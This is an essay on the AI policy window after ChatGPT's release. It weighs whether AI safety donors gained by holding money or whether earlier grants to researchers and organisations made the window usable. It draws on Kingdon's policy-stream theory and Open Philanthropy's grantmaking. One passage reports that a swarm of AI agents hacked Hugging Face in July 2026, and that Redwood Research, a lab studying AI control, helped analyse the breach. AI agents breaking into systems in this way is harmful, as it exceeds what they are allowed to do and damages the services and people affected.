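# AI policy windows after ChatGPT and what they offered donors

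## Policy windows, and the choices open to AI donors in late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Over the following months, legislators, regulators and the public began to pay attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Until then, the subject had occupied a small circle of researchers and a few philanthropists. Some of those philanthropists had funded AI policy research and training for years, while other people who shared their concerns and could have given had kept their money. Did the people who kept their money find better things to fund once politicians were listening? And could anyone have used that political interest without the staff, ideas and organisations that earlier donors had funded?

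A policy window is a limited period in which policymakers can adopt a proposal because a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide. The term comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which set out to explain why the US federal government acts on some problems and ignores others. Political scientists still use his account. For example, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) opens with the point that there are many problems and officials have limited attention to give them, and cites Kingdon for it.

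### Kingdon's three streams

In Kingdon's account of policymaking, people notice problems, devise solutions and make political choices in three separate "streams", which can run in any order and usually run at different speeds (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). He rejected the textbook picture of a fixed order, in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out possible answers, and the politician picks the best.

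The problem stream moves faster than the others. Policymakers take up only a fraction of the many problems they could worry about. Their attention often shifts suddenly after a dramatic event, but even a major event may not hold it unless it confirms a worry that people already had at the back of their minds. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only where policymakers know a solution already exists, which matters a good deal for donors.

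Solutions take much longer to develop. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, officials, academics and interest-group analysts share and rework ideas, often for years. Kingdon called this softening up. A proposal survives if specialists think it would work and fits their values, if its cost looks tolerable, and if the public and elected politicians might accept it. Advocates have lunch with people, circulate papers, testify at hearings and draft bills that don't pass. Somebody has to pay their salaries while they do this. Groundwork here mostly means people, research, draft policies, relationships and organisations paid for before policymakers are interested.

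The politics stream determines whether anyone in power has the motive and the opportunity to act. The national mood may shift, interest groups may change their positions, or an election may give the other party control of Congress. Established policy communities can also resist proposals from less experienced advocates, which is a problem for groups founded quickly. Public debate about a problem does not by itself change the politics stream. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14, although parties have traditionally led opinion in Sweden.

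Someone then has to join the streams. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, defines them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting policy change. They usually have a solution ready before a problem appears. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm's project on how AI advocates should prepare for a crisis, concludes that the groups with the most influence on legislation are those that refined their proposals beforehand.

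Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophe. In the winter of 2020–21 it wrote *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which begins with a philanthropic example from the break-up of the Soviet Union. The break-up left more than 27,000 nuclear weapons in a disintegrating state. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others on how to control the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged a briefing for two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, who by Nunn's account built a consensus among their colleagues within three to four weeks. Carter stayed after the briefing to draft the bill with the senators' staff. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

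The story is encouraging for donors, but it is less clear what they should learn from it. The foundations acted quickly when they saw the Soviet state fracturing, not ahead of time, but their money went to people who already knew enough about nuclear weapons to write something useful at speed. It is also unclear what would have happened without the grant. According to Carter's later account, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, the two senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when he walked in.

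The Commons Library, an archive for campaigners, draws on a summary of Kingdon to list several reasons why policy windows close: people believe the problem is fixed, they decide that nothing will happen, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. Most windows close before anyone has used them. When a window is open and major legislation looks likely to pass, interested parties rush to attach their favourite ideas to the bill, so an advocate who arrives late has to compete with many others.

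Scholars apply the theory loosely. Of the 3,459 articles that DeLeo and colleagues found citing the framework between 2014 and 2022, only 334 had abstracts showing that they applied it. DeLeo and colleagues also quote an earlier review's complaint that analysts use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. A window is easy to identify after a law has passed, but a donor in 2019 could not have used the framework to predict when the next one would open.

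### Why attention fades, and what it leaves behind

Anthony Downs, an economist, had offered a different account of fading attention in 1972. His issue-attention cycle has five stages: a problem exists but few people notice it; the public discovers it with alarm and great enthusiasm for solving it; people realise what they would have to give up to solve it; interest gradually declines; and the issue settles into a quieter state, though not quite back to where it began. Downs attributes the loss of enthusiasm to the public's realisation in the third stage, whereas in Kingdon's account a window may close through bad luck or a change of personnel.

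Downs relied on his impressions of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or other body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas the paper highlights (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. Government had set up offices with staff, budgets and clients, and these remained when the public lost interest. But the paper's own figures show no such rise for housing after its peak in the 1940s. Decades are also too coarse a unit to show whether a window lasts eighteen months or four years. Still, the evidence suggests that a donor who misses the peak of attention may find better conditions than existed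 before it.

### The warning of 2021

People working on AI policy were writing about windows of opportunity well before ChatGPT. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) urged researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about more distant dangers to cooperate on policy, partly because of a "closing window of opportunity". Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, so she had some view of how policy was forming.

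Stix and Maas, unlike Kingdon, used "window" to mean the period when AI policy was young enough for people to choose how to frame the problem and which instruments to use. They expected the field to become harder to change as public perceptions and commercial interests settled. Political moods might also turn, or other groups might organise faster and entrench a less helpful view of AI among policymakers, as Stix and Maas thought talk of an "arms race" was already doing. On this view, the best time to act is before most politicians care, and a surge of public attention may arrive just as the useful choices are disappearing. They argued from precedents rather than direct evidence from AI, and conceded that the field was too young for anyone to measure its effects. One precedent was the scientists who organised against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped set the stage for the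 1972 treaty limiting them.

Stix and Maas also discussed the opposite view, that future AI systems and future politics would be so different that policy work should wait until things were clearer. They doubted that many people held this view firmly, but the field's largest funder held a similar one.

### What money could buy in November 2022

Open Philanthropy did not know whether achieving a given policy goal would be good or bad, a problem it called sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In the funder's example, a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If the chance of benefit stays the same but there is also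 a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. Many policy goals failed the funder's test for this reason, and it had no concrete list of goals it was confident in.

So it mostly funded work that would be useful whatever the right policy proved to be. It lists 37 grants with some bearing on AI governance between 2015 and 2020, 17 of them in 2020. Much of the money for research and advice went to think tanks and universities: the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center, RAND, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford. It also paid for scholarships and 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that steers people towards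 work on such problems. None of the grants went to a group whose main business was lobbying for AI safety laws.

The field around these grants was small. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) called it new and relatively neglected; Open Philanthropy had funded Allan Dafoe's own research. GovAI, one of the field's best-known groups, had by July 2022 received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The big funders were also less dependable by late 2022. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half that year, its chief executive reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), and the FTX Future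 Fund, a large new donor, collapsed in November along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

Donors could therefore fund research and training through existing organisations. They had far fewer options for funding advocacy (persuading policymakers or the public to adopt a policy), and would probably have had to help start a new organisation to do it.

In the United States, the recipient's legal form also affects whether a gift is tax-deductible and how much of it can fund political work. A 501(c)(3), named after a clause of the tax code, is an ordinary charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates. Most think tanks and universities are 501(c)(3)s. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but donors get no deduction. At the top federal income tax rate of 37 per cent, a deductible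 dollar costs the donor about 63 cents, so for the same after-tax cost a donor can give almost 1.6 times as much to a charity as to a lobbying group. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Gifts to super PACs are not deductible either.

### Who counts as having waited

In this test, a waiting donor is one who had money to give to AI safety before ChatGPT's release and chose to hold it. A late-arriving donor is one who gave only after the release because they lacked the money or the interest before then.

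Michael Dickens may be an example of a donor who waited. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he describes making a large sum at a technology startup "a few years back" and putting much of it into a donor-advised fund, an account that earns the tax deduction at once and lets the donor choose the charities later. (He gives no exact date, so the money may have come after ChatGPT.) He asks how fast to spend the fund when he does not know how long he has before AI makes his money irrelevant, and he notes that early gifts can compound. Money in a donor-advised fund cannot go to a super PAC, and the institutions that run such funds seldom let it go to a 501(c)(4), so someone who saved this way for a political opportunity had already given up much of the ability to pay for politics.

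Donors who arrived late are easier to find. Fortune (2026) describes people newly rich from AI moving shares into donor-advised funds before their companies go public, and deciding later where to give. They may become important donors, but they aren't evidence that waiting was wise, because they had nothing to hold back in 2019. New institutions are a less reliable sign of new money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five grantmaking bodies launched since the start of 2023, and one of them, Lightspeed Grants, got part of its funds from Tallinn, who had been giving for years.

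Waiting donors and late arrivals are easy to confuse because both gave after ChatGPT and may have funded the same groups. The test applies only to waiting donors, since only they faced a choice between giving early and giving late. Late arrivals affect the test because they compete with waiting donors, who no longer need to fund the good projects that late arrivals support.

### What a fair test would compare

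The relevant comparison is between the marginal opportunities, meaning what one more donated dollar would achieve, before, during and after the window. A famous success in 2023 by an old grantee shows that some earlier dollars did well, but not what one more dollar would have achieved when those grants were made or in 2023.

A rule of thumb from Open Philanthropy makes the comparison more exact. Berger explains that where the funder lacks good data, it assumes logarithmic returns, so if the money available to a field falls by 1 per cent, the next dollar achieves about 1 per cent more. If a field spends F in some period and achieves k × ln F, the next dollar achieves k/F, where k stands for how much the circumstances allow money to do. A window raises k, but it also attracts new donors, who raise F. If, to use invented numbers, political attention triples k while new money doubles F, a dollar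 given in the window achieves one and a half times what it would have before. If new money quadruples F instead, the dollar achieves only three-quarters as much, and a donor who had waited for the window needed an investment gain of at least a third to break even.

But the value of k during the window depends partly on what earlier donors did. If a think tank funded in 2019 is the reason a senator's office has a workable bill in 2023, the 2019 gift did some good at the time and also made later donations more useful. Berger estimated that the set of grants worth making to reduce global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, had been growing by about 50 per cent a year, and he attributed this to growth in the number of people working on those risks. The two main views differ here. One donor can gain by waiting while others build, but if all donors had waited, the window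 might have been worth very little.

A useful comparison of the periods would need evidence on which good projects lacked money in each, how quickly new groups could use money, and what policymakers would have done anyway. It should also cover the period after the window, because donors who hold money back can wait too long, and Peters and Hogwood's work on agencies suggests that some opportunities remain after public interest has gone. Even a perfect comparison would have limits, because we now know when ChatGPT appeared. A donor deciding in 2019 had to weight the value of an open window by the chance that one would open in time, and a single window that did open is weak evidence about that chance.

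## The case that donors gained by waiting

Nobody appears to have published a complete argument for holding money until a political opening like the one that followed ChatGPT. Various people have defended parts of it, some without meaning to recommend delay. Their combined case is that political attention makes advocacy money go further, new kinds of groups appear for donors to fund, donors learn which policies are workable, and invested money grows in the meantime.

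An older economic argument for giving later relies mainly on growth. It uses the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηc, a standard tool for comparing present and future consumption. The real return on investments is r, the growth rate of consumption is c, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ measures how much people prefer having things sooner simply because it is sooner. A donor who doesn't share that impatience can do more good by investing the money and giving it later. If investments return 7 per cent a year, consumption grows by 3.5 per cent and η is 1, a dollar invested for ten years does nearly 40 per cent more good than a dollar given today. The calculation suits a charity that gives cash to poor people, whose needs change gradually. It fits AI policy less well, because a chance to influence a law can appear or vanish within months.

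### Attention and the yield of advocacy

Berger gave the best-informed account of what ChatGPT changed for donors when he reviewed Open Philanthropy's priorities in March 2024. The funder chooses causes by their importance (how much is at stake, and for how many), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether money can bring about progress). Berger thought AI risk had become more important because rapid advances had led him to expect larger effects on society, though some of his colleagues had expected such advances all along. Newspapers no longer neglected the subject, but he still saw little money for it from other philanthropists. On tractability, he pointed to a "raft of legislation", high-level international meetings and new government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. The range of policies that people consider politically possible,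 known as the Overton window, had widened a good deal.

Advocacy money mostly pays for staff time, and an hour of that time should achieve more when a legislator already wants a bill. Berger did not estimate how much more, but he did estimate the effect of another change, the collapse of the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, so the collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Under its logarithmic rule, that made the next dollar more than twice as useful. A donor who held back in 2021 and gave in 2023 would have gained from the collapse as well as from ChatGPT, so the policy window accounts for only part of the gain.

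A patient donor might have avoided grants like the one Open Philanthropy gave to help buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful. Berger says the purchase would not have met Open Philanthropy's standard after FTX collapsed, and the funder later asked the owner to sell.

Open Philanthropy also left some opportunities for others. Its grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff handling them only doubled, and Berger admits that it lacked the people to pursue every opportunity created by the new interest in AI. Someone with spare money and time could have looked for the ones it missed. But Berger was not recommending delay. He thought the funder's early grants had prepared its grantees for the policy debate, which is the main argument against waiting.

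### Groups that donors could not have funded earlier

The shortage of advocacy groups had eased by November 2024, when Michael Dickens, the donor with the donor-advised fund, compared 28 organisations with some connection to AI policy. One was PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies Congress for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Another was the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that had already drafted a model bill to require permits for the most advanced systems and give the government emergency powers to shut one down.

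But Dickens wanted groups that tried to persuade policymakers, focused on extinction risk, worked on US policy and needed money. Only three of the 28 met all four conditions: PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, and Palisade, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to officials.

Individual donors had some advantage with groups like these because large institutions often avoided them. As a rule of thumb, Dickens did not fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded, partly because he distrusted its judgement on AI policy. In the comments on *stop donating to ai safety research*, the post's author defends using a group's legal form as a quick guide to who else will fund it, because a donor willing to forgo a tax deduction can support a 501(c)(4) that others won't. A commenter points out that several advocacy groups, including PauseAI US and Palisade, are 501(c)(3)s. Money saved in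 a donor-advised fund could therefore reach some of the new advocacy groups, though not those with the most freedom to lobby.

### Learning which policies are workable

Waiting is most attractive to a donor who fears backing the wrong policy. In Open Philanthropy's $1 million example of sign uncertainty, a 20 per cent chance of harm halved the grant's expected value from 40 units to 20. If two years of public debate would reveal whether the policy was harmful, and the donor would drop it if so, the expected value would return to 40 units. The donor would also have a 20 per cent chance of keeping the $1 million to spend on something else. This assumes that the grant would be equally effective after the delay.

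Dickens changed his mind after ChatGPT. He had once been even more pessimistic about policy than about technical research, but by late 2024 he thought policy was the better use of donations. Concern about extinction had become nearly mainstream, and SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, had won wide support before the governor vetoed it. In his rough model, which used inputs he described as made up, policy was worth about three times as much per dollar as research. He had mainly learned that the public and many legislators would accept regulation. Their support doesn't show whether a particular rule would make AI safer, which was Open Philanthropy's original worry.

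Waiting to learn has its own risks, as Berger found with lead poisoning. In 2019, Open Philanthropy began considering whether to fund work on lead exposure, and it commissioned a report that was published in 2021. It made only three grants in the next two and a half years before starting work in earnest. Each postponement looked reasonable at the time, but Berger called the result a "painfully long delay" and a mistake.

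### Money that grows in the meantime

Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has a policy that is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He was an early investor in Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as was Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Good Ventures. Tallinn hopes for a high return, but he also expects safety work to need more money if AI advances quickly. AI investments should do well in that case, and he gives more when he is richer.

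A hypothetical example shows why that link is valuable. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, AI shares triple and a dollar of safety work becomes twice as useful. If it advances slowly, neither changes. A dollar invested in AI shares would then do 3.5 times as much good, on average, as a dollar given now. An ordinary investment that doubled in both cases would have the same average return but do only three times as much good.

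An investor who wants AI developed more cautiously is helping to pay for its development, or at least appears to approve of it. Tallinn hesitated to invest in Anthropic for that reason, but he believed the company could have raised the money elsewhere. Investments can also be hard to sell when the donor needs cash. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn gave illiquid holdings and cryptocurrency prices as reasons they were not larger. About half of his giving went through other channels.

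Estimates of the return to expect differ widely. Dickens generally assumes 5 per cent a year after inflation. OscarD, a commenter on his 2026 post, suggested 50 to 100 per cent, citing the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. Over four years, 5 per cent a year turns a dollar into $1.22, while 50 per cent turns it into about $5. Dickens replied that other investors can see the same record, so share prices should already reflect it, and that stocks with three to five exceptional years behind them have tended to lag the market afterwards. That is a good reason not to assume in advance that AI shares will soar, but it doesn't change the returns of people who already owned them.

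### MacAskill's case for saving

The philosopher William MacAskill has taken the argument for saving furthest. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from Forethought, the research group where he works, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss holding most philanthropic money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI and their abilities rise very fast. MacAskill thinks donors who take this prospect seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold, because markets have not priced it in.

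He also denies that donors must spend before human-level AI arrives. Organisations grow slowly today because good staff are hard to find, but once AI systems can fully replace human workers, donors could buy AI labour instead. Thinking would become cheap, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find "crazy philanthropic bargains", for example in research on defences against pandemics. In October 2026, MacAskill repeated the case for buying AI labour in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, where he and Mia Taylor also suggested that wealthy donors hand much of their giving to other people.

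In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that an early draft of MacAskill's argument proposed that a large donor give away about 5 per cent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N proposes 30 to 50 per cent. MacAskill's position is less extreme than the 5 per cent suggests, since he sees present opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best use of money is often to prepare for effective giving later, which is close to what groundwork means here.

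Carol N's main objection to waiting is that other donors' money grows too. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, half of this year's philanthropic funding, and waits until it has grown to $10 billion. Many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money also grows tenfold, from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion. The donor's share of funding falls from half to about 1 per cent. If a donor's impact is proportional to that share, as Carol N assumes, circumstances would have to become about fifty times more favourable to make up for the wait. On this view, investment gains help a donor only if they exceed other donors' gains, so a donor who holds the same shares as the others gains nothing by holding them. There is some sign that this money is arriving. nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, quotes MacAskill calling Anthropic's stock market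 flotation "a huge unlock of charitable money", due to arrive in stages over the following year.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments under Carol N's post, objected more bluntly that by the time of an intelligence explosion, people will either have already lost control or have more funding than they need. Carol N traces the disagreement to what the money is for. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so he puts more weight on steering towards the best of them than on survival itself. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has to spend before it happens.

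Forethought lists MacAskill's doubts about the argument, including the risk that donors' values drift during a long wait and the possibility that giving well at scale depends on slow real-world lessons that AI labour can't speed up. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The argument also concerns a later period than the one discussed here, so someone who had followed it strictly in 2019 would have kept most of their money through 2023 as well.

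### Donors who held money

Few donors have left a public record of holding money before ChatGPT and giving it to AI policy afterwards. Dickens comes closest. In *Thoughts on My Donation Process* he says he paid into his donor-advised fund while "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate). By 2024 he had worried about AI for about a decade but had never given directly to reduce the risk of human extinction. That November he listed $40,000 of gifts to AI policy: $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to its international sister group PauseAI Global, and $5,000 to a small project that tests which messages about AI risk persuade people. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) described his priorities as mostly unchanged.

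Dickens is at best a partial example. By 2024 he had money left, new groups to choose from and evidence of political support, so he did benefit in the ways that advocates of waiting describe. But he had not been saving for a political opening. He found the subject of extinction emotionally off-putting, and had instead supported animal welfare groups and research into which causes matter most. He also does not now favour holding everything back. The recommended schedule in his 2026 model, which assumes a median of seven years before AI makes his money irrelevant, is to give about 20 per cent of the fund in the first year and smaller amounts later.

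The other candidates are weaker still. Tallinn kept a large part of his wealth invested but gave throughout. Open Philanthropy had made grants in the field for years before it paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, and it lifted the pause early in 2023. Neither set money aside for a policy window and then spent it on one. Other donors may have done so privately, since donor-advised funds need not reveal which account a gift came from. But the public record probably still makes waiting look better than it was, because people who held their money and then lost interest have little reason to write about it.

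### When waiting pays

A simple rule brings the parts of the case together. Let M0 be the good that a dollar does if given now, and M1 the good that a dollar does during a window. A dollar held back grows to g dollars, and p is the chance that a usable window comes. Waiting wins if

p × g × (M1/M0) > 1.

Whether a window is usable depends on the donor as well as on politics. If a window has a 70 per cent chance of opening, and the donor has an 80 per cent chance of still wanting to give and an 80 per cent chance of finding a suitable group in time, then p is only about 45 per cent. The table gives the value of M1/M0 at which a donor breaks even.

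| Chance of a usable window (p) | Growth of the money (g) | Break-even M1/M0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A growth figure of 0.75 is plausible. In March 2024, Berger reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets were still about a quarter below their level at the end of 2021. A figure of 5 corresponds to four years of growth at the lower end of OscarD's forecast.

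The rule counts money as worthless if no window comes, though the donor could often still fund something. With even odds and 10 per cent growth, the break-even ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 if a dollar without a window does half as much good as it would have done at the start, and to about 0.8 if it does just as much. People who expect AI to overtake human institutions within a few years have reason to use the original rule, because on their view the leftover money may never be useful.

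Waiting looks better in hindsight because everybody now knows that a window came. If p, the chance of a window, is set at 1 and money grows by 10 per cent, waiting looks right as long as a dollar in the window is at least about 0.9 times as useful as before. Suppose the window in fact made each dollar one and a half times as useful. A donor who waited then did 65 per cent more good than one who gave at once. But if the chance of a window had been one in two, and the money would have been worthless without it, the expected return on waiting was only 0.825 of the return on giving immediately, so waiting was the worse choice when it was made, even though it turned out better.

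Berger applies similar reasoning to grants made too freely. The Wytham Abbey purchase fell below a standard that the funder adopted after FTX collapsed, but he did not think that alone made it a serious error. He argued that a funder with no such grants would have been spending too cautiously before the collapse. A decision to wait should likewise be judged by the odds as they looked at the time, not by a good outcome alone. Those odds were hard even for specialists to judge. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk since 2015 and expected rapid progress in the technology, but the scale of public interest after ChatGPT still surprised it.

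## The case that earlier funding made the window usable

In March 2024 Berger wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees had worked on AI risk for years and were "well-prepared" to play important roles in the policy debate. He thought that without Open Philanthropy's efforts to develop the field, fewer people with AI expertise could have helped, and "policymakers would have been slower to act". If he is right, a donor who waited until 2023 to give was relying on work that earlier donors had funded.

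Berger was judging his own organisation's grants, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without them. He credits grantees with contributing to that year's main events in AI policy, including Britain's AI safety summit and the American executive order on AI, but he doesn't say how much they contributed or how much slower policymakers would have been without the grants. A six-month delay would waste half of a one-year window but only a tenth of a five-year one.

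### How groundwork becomes influence

Early donors mostly funded people. Open Philanthropy was unsure which policies to support, so it funded research and training and let its grantees pursue whatever they thought promising, as Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

Some of the people who gain expertise this way later draft proposals. A senator who worries about AI needs a bill to vote on, and somebody has to work out which AI systems it covers, what their developers must report and which agency has the legal power to require those reports.

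Trust usually takes longer to build, because congressional staff learn over several years whose briefings are accurate and who will answer a question the same day. When an issue draws public attention and an official has a few weeks to produce something, she is likely to call people she already knows. In an interview with the journalist Ben Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger described another route, in which regulators can later hire the specialists whom philanthropists supported before governments were ready to act.

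These steps mostly have to happen in order, and money speeds up some more than others. A donor can pay for ten researchers instead of five, but can't fit three years of dealings with a committee's staff into three months, although a new group can gain some trust at once by hiring a former committee aide. Heavy reliance on one early funder can also make people trust a field less. Berger acknowledges that the sudden interest in AI brought media scepticism about Open Philanthropy's influence, which some people thought undue.

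Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is an example of this sequence. Open Philanthropy helped it get started. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. But the request came from a company rather than a legislature, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT. Redwood had also received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, so recent money had paid for part of its readiness.

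Groundwork can also fail when a window does open. Open Philanthropy supported biosecurity specialists for years before COVID-19, and the pandemic then brought their field intense public attention. The early work led to some useful accomplishments, but in an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger calls the global response "deeply suboptimal" and says that governments have still not carried out most of the necessary reforms. He also says that Open Philanthropy now puts less weight on whether a problem looks solvable, because windows open and close unexpectedly. That is a reason to prepare before a window is in sight, though it doesn't make the preparation more likely to succeed.

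A further difficulty for AI safety was that the people Open Philanthropy funded disagreed with one another. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers from groups it had supported. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, RAND found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The conditions differed somewhat, but an official who consulted both groups would have heard conflicting advice. Berger and Oehlsen regard such disagreement as a strength, and funding people who disagree is a sensible hedge for a funder unsure which policies are good. But it also makes it harder for a field to agree on one proposal before a window closes.

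### Early grants that compound

Berger makes a more general case for early money in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026). He argues that early grants compound, especially in AI safety, because small projects grow into institutions that train other people.

His main example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which prepares people for research careers in AI safety. In 2019 it was a side project of students associated with a Stanford group on existential risks, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

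An early start might matter so much because a programme can grow before a policy window opens. Suppose a training programme doubles in size every year. If a grant lets it open two years sooner, it will be four times as large when the window opens as it would otherwise have been, and few investments quadruple in two years. But if the programme reaches its natural size before then, the head start may make little difference apart from the extra graduates it has produced.

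The first $250,000 accounts for only part of what MATS has done. A growing programme needs new money every year, and the donors who pay for later cohorts deserve much of the credit for them. With so many applicants for each place, some alumni would probably have found another way into the field. Berger also chose an example that succeeded, and his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, as disclosed in a footnote.

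His second example comes from housing policy. In the early 2010s many academics thought that zoning rules made homes more expensive, but almost nobody was organising around the issue. Open Philanthropy began funding the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement in 2015. As Berger recounts in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, one grant let Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who volunteered in his spare time, campaign full-time. Hanlon later founded California YIMBY, which helped win a 2025 state law allowing blocks of flats near frequent public transport. That law, one of the movement's largest victories, came after ten years of groundwork and without any single event comparable to ChatGPT, so a donor waiting for such an event might have given nothing in that time.

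Parts of Coefficient Giving's letter are less encouraging for a donor who had spare money in 2019. Berger recalls that the field was short of talent and strategic clarity at first, so one more dollar would probably have achieved less than the average early dollar did. He also says that before the funder could make many of its best grants, its staff had to recruit a founder or in effect build the organisation. A donor without time for that work could not have made those grants.

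### How long organisations take to grow

Carol N makes a similar argument against MacAskill's proposal to hold money for an intelligence explosion. A new organisation needs calendar time to work out what to do and whether anyone wants it, build trust among its staff, and gain legitimacy with outsiders. Donors also need calendar time to learn to give well. Those who give now can learn from the results and adjust, and Carol N doubts that people who jump from small gifts to huge ones usually do it well.

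MacAskill also favours spending that prepares for later giving, but he treats it as separate from ordinary giving. Carol N replies that the two are nearly the same, since a grant to a young organisation helps it become able to use more money. They therefore disagree mainly about how much present spending counts as preparation.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, now plans its budget on this reasoning. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of grantmaking in those fields argues that money an organisation receives today is worth more than money it receives in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

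Some of its recent grants suggest that good organisations can start quickly. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the second grant 12 days after the first conversation. Irving had worked on AI safety for years, so his case fits the argument for groundwork fairly well. Tsimerman, however, had made his name in pure mathematics without help from AI safety donors. Neither organisation depends on legislators' trust as a lobbying group does. A quick grant also doesn't guarantee quick results.

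### Giving before other donors arrive

Another argument for giving early is that other donors may give much more later. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) considered dipping into his savings because he expected Anthropic's employees to become major donors once they could sell their shares. He imagined others giving $1 million to his preferred charity this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second option moves $100,000 forward, adding 9 per cent to this year's funding and taking only 1 per cent from next year's. Under Open Philanthropy's logarithmic rule, that $100,000 would do nearly nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

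Kaufman had run a biosecurity programme and knew that expansion takes time. He particularly favoured donations that would prepare organisations to use later funding, and he regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began supporting it.

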